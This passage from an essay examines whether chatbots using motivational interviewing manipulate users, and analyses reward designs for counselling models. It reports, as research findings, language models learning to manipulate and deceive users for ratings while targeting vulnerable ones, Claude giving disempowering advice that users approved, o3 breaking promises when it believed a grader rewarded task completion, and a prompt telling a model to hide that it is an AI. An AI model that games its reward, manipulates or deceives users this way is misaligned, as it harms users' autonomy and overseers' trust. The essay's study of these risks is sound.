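He also finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The 2025 version forbade the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted "selective emphasis" as a form of steering. Drawing out the writer's own wish to protect the sister hardly serves an agenda of the model's, though a strict reader might think the rule excluded evoking because it is selective by design. The same version rejected a reply telling a suicidal user that there are many great things to live for, which fits MI's preference for the person's own reasons.

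The new version also discourages agreeing with the user who wrote the lithium message. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what they want to hear.

*Claude's Constitution* is Anthropic's final authority on how its general-access Claude models should behave, and the company uses it in training. When Anthropic published the document in January 2026, it explained that it prefers broad principles because specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, though it keeps fixed rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. The January text asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and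 generally lean towards autonomy. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information.

Both companies' principles allow a model to ask about the sister, and both leave the decision about lithium to the writer. Anthropic says more clearly which way to lean when autonomy and welfare conflict, while OpenAI describes in more detail how a model may help someone reflect. Neither company's principles specify how likely or how grave the harm must be before a model should favour one side. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents.

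## Whether strengthening one side is manipulation

A counsellor who evokes change talk asks more about one side of a person's ambivalence than the other, hoping to affect what the person does. By 1994 William Miller was answering the charge that this is manipulative. The charge is more serious for a chatbot, because its users may not realise that it favours a side. Whether the charge is fair depends partly on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

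### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which means influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). By this definition, the lithium writer's brother would be manipulating the writer if he left an article about relapse on the kitchen table as though by accident, even if the article were true. The definition has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though they are hard to miss.

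Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 he described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if the person dwells too much on something that matters less to the choice. If the brother says the sister never got over the last episode when he knows she did, he is trying to induce a false belief and probably excessive guilt. This version depends on what the manipulator regards as faulty, while some other philosophers use an objective standard. The objective standard is easier to apply to a chatbot, since it is unclear whether a chatbot regards anything as faulty. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to pressure such as nagging, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

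Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that involve no deliberation, such as subliminal advertising as people imagine it, so guilt trips wouldn't count. A looser version covers every influence that works by something other than reasons, but then dressing smartly for a job interview is manipulation too. Jason Hanna offers a version between these, in which at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational influence that makes a person's deliberation worse.

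Rational persuasion is not manipulation under any of the three accounts. A psychiatrist who explains how often people relapse after stopping lithium hides nothing, induces no false belief and gives the writer something to reason about. The accounts also exclude coercion, which works by removing acceptable options. If the writer's parents threaten to throw them out unless they take the tablets, the writer understands the threat and may be reasoning well in deciding to comply.

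Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge is a subtle change in how someone presents a choice, intended to help people choose better without forcing them. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. If a surgeon picks the first wording for that reason, the patient probably won't notice the influence, so it counts as hidden. On Noggle's account it is manipulation only if the patient ends up with a mistaken sense of the risk, and on Hanna's only if the patient deliberates worse. Nutrition labels seem harmless on all three accounts, although the choice of which facts to print can steer people.

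### Applying the accounts to single techniques

Anne Barnhill, another philosopher, suggests setting aside the definition of manipulation for many practical purposes. She would identify what makes an influence seem manipulative, then ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. This approach suits motivational interviewing because some of its techniques are much easier to defend than others.

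An open question about one side is the easiest to defend. When a chatbot asks the lithium writer what stays with them from the last episode, the writer can see the question and has to think to answer it. The writer may not know why the chatbot is asking, but could find out by asking, provided the chatbot answers honestly. The memory is also relevant to the decision. The questioning becomes harder to defend if the chatbot asks about the sister five times and never about the flatness. The writer may then give her too much weight, which is a fault of attention in Noggle's sense.

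A double-sided reflection that ends on the protective reason is closer to a nudge. "You can't go on feeling this flat, and you don't want your sister to go through that again" is accurate and covers both sides, but the counsellor chose the order to favour the protective reason, and few clients would notice. The influence is therefore partly hidden, and it works through the order rather than by giving a reason. This seems to do little harm, since the reflection leaves nothing out and one side has to come last.

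A summary that leaves out sustain talk is much worse. People expect a summary to cover what they said. If the writer spent twenty minutes on the flatness and the summary includes only the sister and the fear of relapse, the writer may form a false picture of their own reasons, and after a long conversation they may not notice the omission. The summary also makes their deliberation worse by leaving out something they would want to consider. It can count as manipulation on all three accounts.

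A real and more difficult example comes from *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, in which Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to act as MI therapists and write the next reply in existing conversations about substance use. They told the models to be selective in summaries to highlight change talk, but to "be sure to not sound insincere by ignoring sustain talk".

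On a charitable reading, the models should mention the client's objections because a summary without them would be insincere. Read literally, the instruction concerns only how the summary sounds, so a model could mention a minor objection for appearances and leave out the main one. That would be harder to detect than omitting every objection, and therefore more deceptive. The prompt requires that any change benefit the client, but it also lists a decrease in sustain talk as a sign of success, and a client might stop voicing an objection simply because the therapist never discusses it.

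No client was misled, because the conversations had already taken place and the clients never saw the models' replies. The wording still matters because a developer could easily use a similar prompt in a real chatbot. A safer prompt would have the model specify which reasons it is summarising and include the person's strongest reason on the other side, in the person's own words.

### The debate about motivational interviewing

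In *Motivational Interviewing*, Miller (1994) separated three things critics might mean by calling MI "manipulative": that it changes behaviour, that it does so in people who never asked to change, or that it may work through processes that aren't immediately apparent. The first is true of any effective therapy, and only the last resembles hidden influence. Miller defended MI as a middle way between passivity and coercion that makes people aware of a conflict between their behaviour and something they value more deeply. But persuasion and manipulation both lie between passivity and coercion, so this position doesn't show which of them MI is.

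Withers (1995), in *Motivational interviewing: A special ethical dilemma?*, replied by asking whether MI raises any ethical issue that other therapies don't, and suggested separating a therapy's goals from its means. The distinction is useful for high-stakes decisions because even a goal as good as keeping someone alive doesn't justify a misleading summary.

The fullest defence is Miller and Rollnick's (2009) *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, which denies that motivational interviewing (MI) is a way of tricking people into doing what they don't want to do. They say the change must be in the client's own interest, and that using MI to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or recruit research subjects would be unethical. Their main argument is that MI draws out a person's own arguments for change. If someone has no motivation to change, they write, "MI cannot manufacture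 it". In Psychwire's *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, Miller says he sees no conflict between eliciting change talk and patient autonomy, because the motivations are the patient's own.

Later critics doubted that MI works only on motives people already have. Writing about organ donation in *Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent*, Black and Forsberg (2014) suggested that reinforcing any statement may influence behaviour, even if the statement doesn't reflect the person's core values. Black and Helgason (2018) developed the objection in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, where they asked whether clinicians may use MI to encourage dying patients to tell their families how ill they are. A patient who has fallen out with their family may have good reasons to stay silent. If the clinician passes over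 those reasons, the patient may decide without having properly considered them.

Black and Helgason concluded that a neutral form of MI is ethically preferable, other things being equal. They still thought steering could be permissible, partly because neutral MI takes more skill to learn and practise. That reason may not apply to a chatbot if its developers can train it either to steer or to stay neutral.

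Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, add that good intentions and respect for autonomy aren't enough protection. A well-meaning oncologist may use MI to steer a patient towards another round of chemotherapy that isn't in the patient's interest. A bookmaker could use it to encourage a thrill-seeker to place risky bets, which is what the thrill-seeker wants. They recommend accepting that MI may sometimes manipulate people and asking when the benefits justify that risk. They think the benefits justify it for HIV medication, because the drugs help the patient and also reduce the risk to others. The case for lithium has to rest more on the benefit to the patient.

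In *Target behaviour*, Smith and Kyriacou (2025) question whether clients are as free to act as MI assumes. They studied MI in British child and family social work, where many clients are poor, and warn that MI can make people responsible for problems they didn't create. Someone who wants to leave a violent partner but has nowhere to go may need a safe place to stay more than another question about their reasons for leaving.

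### Can the method create a motive?

Miller and Rollnick's claim that MI can't manufacture motivation is hard to reconcile with their account of how it works. In the same article, they say that people in MI are "literally talking themselves into change". *Innovations in Psychosocial Care Management for Acute Alcohol‐Related Hepatitis Transplant Recipients* traces this idea to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, according to which people become more committed to what they hear themselves say and defend. If that is right, a counsellor who decides what a client talks about also has some control over what the client comes to believe.

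Miller and Rollnick could reply that MI strengthens a motive without creating it, but a conversation can still supply most of that motive's strength. For example, the lithium writer's wish to see the psychiatrist might rise from 1 to 7 on a ten-point scale during a conversation. Janssen and colleagues also describe MI as assuming that people always have reasons to do something, even when they aren't motivated to do it. If so, almost everyone has some motive to strengthen, so Miller and Rollnick's claim would be true but would protect almost nobody from manipulation.

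Change talk may not reflect what a person values, either. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* points out that feelings such as guilt can produce it, so it doesn't always show that someone is willingly pursuing a change. "I don't want to do that to her again" could express love for the sister or shame about being ill. A chatbot that treated the two alike might deepen the shame.

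Supporters of motivational interviewing can point out that it often fails, even with skilled counsellors, which suggests that it can't produce whatever motive the counsellor wants. Black and Helgason answer that its failure with some clients doesn't rule out that it manipulated others. To tell whether it did, researchers would need to know what clients valued before the session, and they rarely do.

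MI research suggests that any power to get people to talk themselves into a change is small. If it were large, people who produced more change talk should have changed more, but the meta-analysis by Magill and colleagues found no such link. This weakens both the charge of manipulation and the case for using MI. A misleading summary is still objectionable, even if it doesn't change anyone's mind.

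Manipulation may not always be wrong overall. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend may be justified, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot talking to a suicidal person. Preventing a death could justify manipulation, but an honest question about what has kept the person alive needs no such justification, so a developer should first try having the chatbot ask one.

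### When the counsellor is a chatbot

Someone who sees a counsellor about drinking usually knows that the counsellor hopes they will drink less. The lithium writer sent a message to a chatbot and never agreed to counselling. Courts send some clients to counsellors without their full consent, but those clients at least know that they are in counselling. A chatbot user can leave at any time, but has no particular reason to if they don't know that the chatbot is steering them.

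The objection from scale is that one company chooses the direction for millions of people. Suppose a million people tell a chatbot that they want to stop a medicine, and its questions change the decisions of 2% of them, or 20,000 people. If stopping would have been right for one in ten of those, the chatbot has led 2,000 people to the wrong decision. A human counsellor with the same habits and 200 such clients would change four decisions and probably get none of them wrong. Other counsellors would also have different habits, so their mistakes would partly cancel out. (All of these rates are invented.)

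Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found that the moral direction a developer chooses for a model can carry over to its users. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version reasoned from moral rules and the other from consequences. People's judgements moved towards their version's principles. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in how far they leaned towards rules and about 1.0 in how far they leaned towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still about 0.5 and 0.7.

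These models argued for a position, which MI avoids, so evoking a person's own reasons may not have as large an effect. The follow-up also used the same dilemmas, so people may have remembered some of the arguments. Still, the experiment provides some evidence for the objection from scale.

One reply to the charge of manipulation is that a chatbot used by millions will influence them whatever it does. Even agreeing with everyone who wants to stop a medicine encourages them to stop. This is true, but it doesn't justify every deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

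A better reply is that the company can set a rule for the chatbot without determining what users decide. A chatbot that always asks what has held the person back will lead different people to different decisions. The company can also publish the rule so that outsiders can criticise it, which they can't do with the unexamined habits of a thousand counsellors. This reply holds only if the chatbot follows the published rule and the rule allows for cases like a failing kidney.

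A counsellor's session ends after an hour, but a chatbot could bring up the sister every evening for a month. Even if each question were harmless, together they would amount to nagging. The lack of a time limit can also help the user, since the chatbot has no reason to hurry them into a decision.

Finally, the company may gain if people talk for longer. Open questions about painful memories can keep a conversation going, whether or not they help. This comes close to the uses that Miller and Rollnick call unethical, because the method would serve the company's interest. Private clinics that charge by the session have a similar conflict of interest, and not every question they ask is manipulative. Still, the company's conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to check whether the chatbot encourages people to call the psychiatrist and lets the conversation end.

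Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits this worry better than accounts that require trickery or concealment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klenk thinks a manipulator is negligent because they use whatever method works without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A company that kept whichever questions produced the most change talk or the longest conversations could manipulate people in this way without wanting to deceive anyone.

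### The disclosure test and other safeguards

The philosopher Alan Strudler says an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. This suggests testing each technique by asking whether it would still work if the chatbot explained what it was doing and why.

The open question would probably still work if the chatbot explained its purpose. The chatbot could say, "I'm asking about your sister because I think it's worth talking to your psychiatrist before you stop." Some people would become defensive, but the memory would matter to the user as much as before. If the chatbot explained why it had put the sister last in the double-sided reflection, the order would lose any effect it had. The rest of the reflection would still work, because both halves are true.

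The selective summary fails because if the chatbot added, "I've left out what you said about feeling flat," the writer would immediately put it back. The summary passes if the chatbot labels it honestly, for instance as "the reasons you've given for waiting". The study of liver transplant patients selects openly in this way. It gives patients video clips of their own reasons not to drink, taken from an earlier MI session, to watch when they like. Patients have no reason to mistake the clips for a record of the whole session.

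Passing the test shows only that a technique doesn't depend on concealment. The technique may still be unacceptable, since guilt trips and nagging can work even when done openly.

No trial appears to have compared MI in which the counsellor states a preferred direction with MI in which the counsellor doesn't. The New Zealand alcohol trial provides some indirect evidence on disclosure, since evoking worked even though the clients presumably knew that their counsellors wanted them to drink less. So knowing the goal doesn't seem to ruin the method, although the clients may not have known how the counsellors chose their questions.

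Disclosure may matter more with a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may be more open to a model's arguments because they assume it has no hidden agenda. If so, a chatbot that discloses a preference might persuade fewer people. That would be a drawback if the preference is a good one, but the influence it lost would have depended on a false assumption. Developers could measure the effect by randomly assigning users to a version that states its preference or one that doesn't, then asking later what they did and whether the decision felt like their own.

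A simpler safeguard is to include the person's opposing reasons in every summary. This might make MI less effective, since adding a full decisional balance, which explores both sides equally, seemed to cancel its benefit for heavy drinkers. But naming one opposing reason is a much smaller addition, and it shows that the chatbot has listened. For the lithium writer, the flatness is also what the psychiatrist most needs to hear about.

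Asking permission makes up for some of the missing consent. If the chatbot asks, "Would it help to talk about what's kept you on it so far?", the user knows what is coming and can decline. A yes covers that conversation but doesn't entitle the chatbot to bring the subject up again every week. The chatbot doesn't need permission to offer crisis help.

Asking is pointless unless the chatbot accepts a no, and pressing on after a no may not work anyway. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial of motivational interviewing with drug users in which the manual required counsellors to end the single session with a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of the clients grew more committed during the session and almost completely avoided drugs for the next year. In the remaining third, commitment fell back to zero just as the planning began. They went on using drugs often,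 though about half as often as before. These clients may have been less ready from the start, so the plan didn't necessarily cause the difference. Miller and Rollnick still think it would have been better not to press them for a plan.

If the lithium writer says they don't want to talk about their sister, the chatbot should drop the subject and help with what they asked. It can still raise a new danger openly, for instance if the writer later shows signs of mania.

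## Reward functions for conversations about ambivalence

A developer who wants a model to draw out people's own reasons honestly has to turn that aim into a reward. The reward could score whether the user liked a reply, what the user said or did afterwards, or how good the reply was by a counsellor's standards. These scores can differ for the same reply. For example, a user who takes lithium may like being told that they know their own body best, then stop taking it and end up in hospital, while a counsellor would have given the reply a low score immediately.

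### Rewarding approval

Approval is easy to collect because users can give it with a click, but the risks of training on it were known before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of those conversations would have found little wrong. Because the experiment used 2024 models and simulated users, it shows that training on approval can produce this behavior, but not how often it occurs in current chatbots.

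*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in personal areas such as relationships. Among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

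In one pattern, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them without asking what the users wanted from the relationship. If a user was torn about leaving, this advice overrode their doubt, and a reward based on ratings would encourage more such advice.

The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and some people may sincerely want to be told what to do. Users also seem to approve less once they face the consequences. Ratings were below average in conversations where users had already acted in ways they seemed to regret, and some who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me". Training normally uses ratings given right after the reply, before users can act on it and regret doing so. A reward model may not correct this problem. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful,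 honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

### Rewarding what the client says or does next

A reward can instead score the client's next words. In *DeepSAGE*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2026) used simulated clients to train a system to conduct a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful patterns of thought. Half of the reward is for the relevance of the counsellor's reply, and half is for how much the client discloses. Software measures disclosure by counting first-person pronouns and mentions of personal matters such as family or work. This count may show whether a client is opening up, but not which way they are leaning. For example, "I'm stopping my tablets, and my sister will cope" and "I'm keeping my tablets, for my sister's sake" would score about the same, because each contains three first-person pronouns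 and one relative.

*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a counsellor model when the simulated client's emotions improve and when the session advances through its planned stages. A separate classifier checks the emotional change to make the reward harder to game. But feeling better is a poor guide to a high-stakes decision, since the person writing about lithium might feel relieved as soon as they decide to stop taking it.

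Magill and colleagues found that the amount of change talk did not predict later behaviour. This is a reason not to reward change talk directly, even though doing so would seem closer to the aim of motivational interviewing. The easiest way to get more change talk is to ask leading questions, like the Dutch therapist's question about sleeping well. A model rewarded for each statement of change talk would probably learn to ask many such questions.

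A better measure is what the person does later, such as whether the user who wrote about lithium rang the psychiatrist on Monday. To use it, a developer would have to contact people weeks afterwards and work out which of perhaps forty replies influenced what they did. Reinforcement learning also needs many conversations, so researchers usually train on simulated clients, who do nothing after the conversation ends.

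Simulated clients are also too easy to persuade. Qin and colleagues observed that they often switch from resistance to cooperation after a few turns, which makes the counsellor look effective. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained a simulated client to resist. With an ordinary simulated client, a reward based on what the client says would partly credit the counsellor model for the client's tendency to cooperate.

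### DACT: scoring each reply

In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) score only the coach's replies. Their method, DACT, trains both a simulated client and a health coach that uses MI to discuss exercise, diet, sleep and stress. Both start from the same open model, Qwen2.5, and first learn their roles from 3,000 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both parts.

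An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each reply in three steps. It first assigns the client's latest message to one of five states, because the right reply depends on the state.

| Client state | What the client is doing | What the coach should do |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Giving clear change talk | Explore it or begin to plan |
| Ambivalent | Giving both change talk and sustain talk | Acknowledge both sides and explore them |
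| Sustain-resistant | Arguing against change or pushing back | Acknowledge the resistance first |
| Emotional | Expressing mainly difficult feelings | Reflect the feeling, without advice, planning or evoking |
| Informational | Sharing neutral background | Give any reasonable reply |

The judge then labels every sentence of the coach's reply with one of 17 functions. Six are good MI practice: evoking questions, affirmations, summaries, and simple, complex and double-sided reflections. Three are neutral. The other eight are errors: leading questions, premature planning, arguing for change, arguing against sustain talk, reassurance, unsolicited advice, parroting the client, and distorting what the client said.

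Finally, the judge scores the reply from 1 to 5 on empathy, cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk, three scales adapted from the MITI. Long and colleagues broaden the sustain talk scale into a measure of emotional safety, so the judge can score it even when the client offers no sustain talk. A score of 3 is neutral, while 1 or 2 means the coach made a real clinical mistake. The judge must write its reasons before each score. A reply that could be pasted into anyone else's conversation can't score above 3.

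#### Counting what follows a reply

A plain open question may earn only a moderate score but lead the client to say something important two turns later. To credit this, DACT explores several versions of the same conversation. At a branching point, the coach writes three candidate replies and the simulated client answers each in three ways. The conversation then continues and branches again, which produces 81 paths. For each of the three dimensions, the value Q of a turn is:

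Q = r + γ × (average Q of the turns that directly follow)

Here, r is the judge's score for the turn, or 0 if the turn is the client's. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later turns. Because the value of each turn depends on the values of the turns after it, the calculation starts at the end of each path, where Q equals r, and works backwards.

Suppose one reply scores 3 and its continuations have an average value of 4, while another scores 4 and its continuations average 2.5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first is worth 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 and the second 4 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 6.25, so the reply with the lower immediate score ranks higher. DACT used γ = 0.5, which reverses the order by giving 5.0 and 5.25. The two replies tie when γ is two thirds.

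The formula as written also applies the discount at the client's turn, so with γ = 0.5 the coach's next reply counts only a quarter as much as the current one. This favours replies that look good immediately and may undervalue spending ten minutes letting the lithium writer talk about the flatness.

#### Which pairs enter training

Each candidate now has three values, one per dimension. DACT prefers one reply to another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one, a relation called Pareto dominance. Take three candidates with these invented values for change talk, sustain talk and empathy:

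| Replies compared | Does the pair enter training? |
|---|---|
| X (5, 5, 6) and Y (5, 4, 5) | Yes, with X preferred |
| X (5, 5, 6) and Z (6, 3, 6) | No, because Z is better on change talk and worse on sustain talk |
| Y (5, 4, 5) and Z (6, 3, 6) | No, because each is better on something |

Long and colleagues don't add the three values together because they know of no principled clinical basis for weighting them. That is a fair reason, but it means these comparisons don't teach the coach to avoid the trade-off in reply Z, which pushes harder for change and handles the client's objections worse. DACT doesn't reward Z for this trade-off, but it is the one that worries critics of MI.

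The coach then trains on the surviving pairs with direct preference optimisation, using roughly 50 to 70 pairs in each of 13 rounds. The client trains on the same conversations with the preferences reversed, so a client message counts as better if it leads to worse coaching. Training also keeps the client close to its original version, because a client trained only to make the coach fail could stop sounding like a real person.

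The client soon learned to express distress more often than ambivalence. The rubric allows few good replies to a distressed client, so this was the easiest way to lower the coach's marks. Long and colleagues ran every version of the client against the same untrained coach, and the judge at first classed 80% of the client's messages as ambivalent and 13.5% as emotional. By the eighth round, only 14% were ambivalent and 82.5% were emotional. The harder client did improve the coach, which averaged 4.25 against the eighth-round client, compared with 3.10 for a coach trained with an unchanging client. But the coach also got much less practice with ambivalence, which had recovered to only a third of the client's messages by the twelfth round.

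#### Results and human checks

The researchers compared four coaches, each talking to four kinds of simulated client. The table gives the averages.

| Coach | Mean score (1–5) | Sentences containing an MI error |
|---|---|---|
| DACT | 4.24 | 0.33% |
| GPT-5.5, with the scoring rules in its prompt | 3.99 | 12.54% |
| GPT-5.5, with the same prompt as DACT | 3.73 | 11.62% |
| DACT's coach before preference training | 2.77 | 25.45% |

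DACT made far fewer errors, but its lead in the mean score comes mostly from the eighth-round client, with which the better GPT-5.5 coach scored only 3.33. With the client designed to be ambivalent, GPT-5.5 with the scoring rules scored highest, at 4.69, while the averages imply about 4.6 for DACT. A strong model with detailed instructions therefore did about as well as the specially trained one in conversations about ambivalence.

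The judge that supplied the training signal also scored the final test, so the scores partly measure how well the coach learned that judge's preferences. They also come from conversations without real clients. To check the judge, Long and colleagues showed 80 pairs of replies to a trained MI practitioner, who didn't know which reply the judge had preferred. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 pairs (77.5%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had chosen the pairs with the largest score gaps, and the practitioner used the same rubric as the judge. Agreement also fell from 90% in the third round to 65% in the ninth, then rose to 75% in the twelfth. They think agreement fell because the differences between replies became subtler as the coach improved. If so, the reward is least reliable late in training, when the obvious mistakes are gone.

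### MIThinker: rewarding the counsellor's thoughts

Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) train MIThinker, a small language model, to write a counsellor's private thoughts about a client. A larger model, such as GPT-4o, then reads those thoughts and writes the reply.

Transcripts don't record what counsellors were thinking, so the researchers had a language model reconstruct it. They took 110 high-quality sessions from AnnoMI, the public set of MI conversations that Ali used to test AutoMISC. For each counsellor reply, the model was given the conversation and the reply, and wrote thoughts that could have led to it. These covered the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, as well as the counsellor's choice of strategy. The researchers kept a thought if it helped GPT-4o write a reply closer to the counsellor's than it wrote without the thought. If it didn't, a model criticised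 and rewrote the thought, up to five times. This produced 31,444 thoughts for 2,322 replies.

After fine-tuning MIThinker on these thoughts, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward that adds three parts:

- Format is 1 if the thought covers everything it should, and 0 otherwise.
- Alignment is the share of six items (the five assessments of the client and the strategy) that match the reconstructed thought.
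- Reasonableness is a score between 0 and 1 from a general reward model trained on human preferences.

A complete thought that matches on four of the six items and scores 0.7 for reasonableness earns 1 + 0.67 + 0.7 = 2.37 out of a possible 3. Neither the client's response nor the larger model's later reply affects this reward.

MIThinker's categories also suit ambivalence less well than DACT's. Its prompt has the model describe what the client wants as change talk, sustain talk or "neutral talk", and defines neutral talk as showing ambivalence. The lithium message would probably count as neutral, although its writer has strong wishes on both sides. The model can still record elsewhere in the thought that a client is aware of a problem but ambivalent about it.

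With GPT-4o writing the replies, the system made 1.17 reflections per question, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4o with a basic prompt, and 94.7% of its responses were consistent with MI. GPT-4o also judged the replies and, on a five-point scale, gave them 3.14 for cultivating change talk, 3.07 for softening sustain talk, 3.17 for partnership and 3.11 for empathy. Human counsellors in good sessions scored 0.8 to 1.1 points higher, between 3.88 and 4.19, although Yang and colleagues call the system's scores comparable to theirs.

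The main comparison was with CAMI, which some of the same researchers had built in 2025. CAMI uses separate modules to infer the client's state, search for topics that might motivate the client, choose a strategy and write the reply. The success rate is the share of 190 simulated clients in whom the counsellor evoked motivation to change.

| Model writing the replies | Basic prompt | With MIThinker | CAMI |
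|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 30.5% | 49.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 46.8% | 53.1% |

MIThinker is much faster. It takes about five seconds per turn, while CAMI takes 33 to 47, or about 20 if its modules run in parallel. CAMI's advantage was largest among the 40 clients whose motivation concerned relationships. With GPT-4o, CAMI succeeded with 70% of these clients and MIThinker with 45%. Yang and colleagues attribute this advantage to CAMI's search for motivating topics. In the lithium conversation, discovering that the sister is a motivating topic may matter more than how well the counsellor phrases the question about her.

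All of this evidence comes from simulated counselling. The AnnoMI sessions are staged demonstrations with actors. GPT-4o played the clients in the test, so a "success" there means that one language model got another to express motivation.

The prompt for the model that writes the replies also raises an honesty problem, because it forbids the model to mention motivational interviewing or reveal that it is an AI. The clients were simulated, so nobody was deceived, but the same prompt would deceive real users, and the reward would not penalise this.

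### Three replies to the lithium message

The published DACT rubric is detailed enough to apply by hand to the three replies from the lithium example. Suppose the change under discussion is seeing the psychiatrist before altering the medication. The judge should class the message as ambivalent, and plausible scores would be:

| Reply | Change talk | Sustain talk | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that the writer wants to feel like themselves, and says they know their own body best | 2 | 2 | 3 |
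| Warns about relapse and advises seeing the psychiatrist | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reflects both the flatness and the sister, then asks what stays with them about that time | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The question scores highest by a wide margin, as it should. But the agreeing reply also ranks above the accurate warning, because two of its scores are higher and none are lower. Unless the continuations changed this order, training would teach the model to prefer sycophancy to a warning. A lenient judge might even count "you know your own body best" as respect for autonomy, which would widen the gap between the agreeing reply and the warning.

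Adding the advice about the psychiatrist would lower the question's scores. Under DACT's rules, unsolicited advice caps the first two scores at 2 however good the rest of the reply is, so the combination would score about 2, 2 and 4. Training would then teach the model to ask the question and leave out the advice. The model could avoid the penalty by first asking, for instance, "Would it help if I said something about stopping suddenly?" Asking first is good practice in MI, but a user who closes the chat without answering never gets the information.

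The rule would be dangerous in a crisis. If someone in despair says they can't go on, giving them a helpline number counts as advice to an emotional client, which scores 1 for softening sustain talk. Long and colleagues designed the rubric for conversations with people discouraged about exercise or diet, where holding back advice makes sense. A developer who reused it for high-stakes decisions would need safety rules that override the reward.

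#### What the rewards leave out

Neither system determines which change would be good for the person. DACT's judge classifies statements in favour of the status quo as sustain talk, and the lithium writer's status quo is taking the drug. The coach would therefore learn to encourage the writer's wish to stop and play down the memory of the sister, unless the developer specifies another target.

With that target, a mirror-image reply would score very well: "You keep thinking about your sister, and you're tired of feeling flat. What would you get back if you stopped?" It also reflects both sides and asks a specific open question, so it could earn the same 5, 5 and 4. In MIThinker, the direction comes from a slot in the prompt for the client's "problematic behaviour". If a developer wrote "taking lithium" there, the system would try to motivate people to stop taking it. Because these rewards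 would train a model to push in either direction equally well, developers have to decide which side to support, if any, before they design the reward.

Neither reward scores respect for autonomy separately. DACT partly covers it by penalising arguing and unsolicited advice. Its score for softening sustain talk also credits a coach who emphasises the client's freedom to choose or makes room for them to say no. But the judge scores one reply at a time, so a coach could score well on every reply and still nag the client over time. Yang and colleagues measured partnership when they tested MIThinker, but didn't include it in the reward.

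### Proposed additions, and how a model could game them

The three additions proposed below have not been tested. Each would give the developer more control over what the model learns, but would also add a score that the model could learn to maximize in unintended ways.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) shows why that matters. The researchers tested whether models do what they think the grader rewards even when users or developers want something else. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made copies with opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences.

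Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

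Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, so a counselling model might behave differently. But the scores alone wouldn't reveal whether it attends to the user or only to the judge, because the two kinds of model write different replies only when the judge is wrong or absent.

#### A penalty for leaving out the person's opposing reasons

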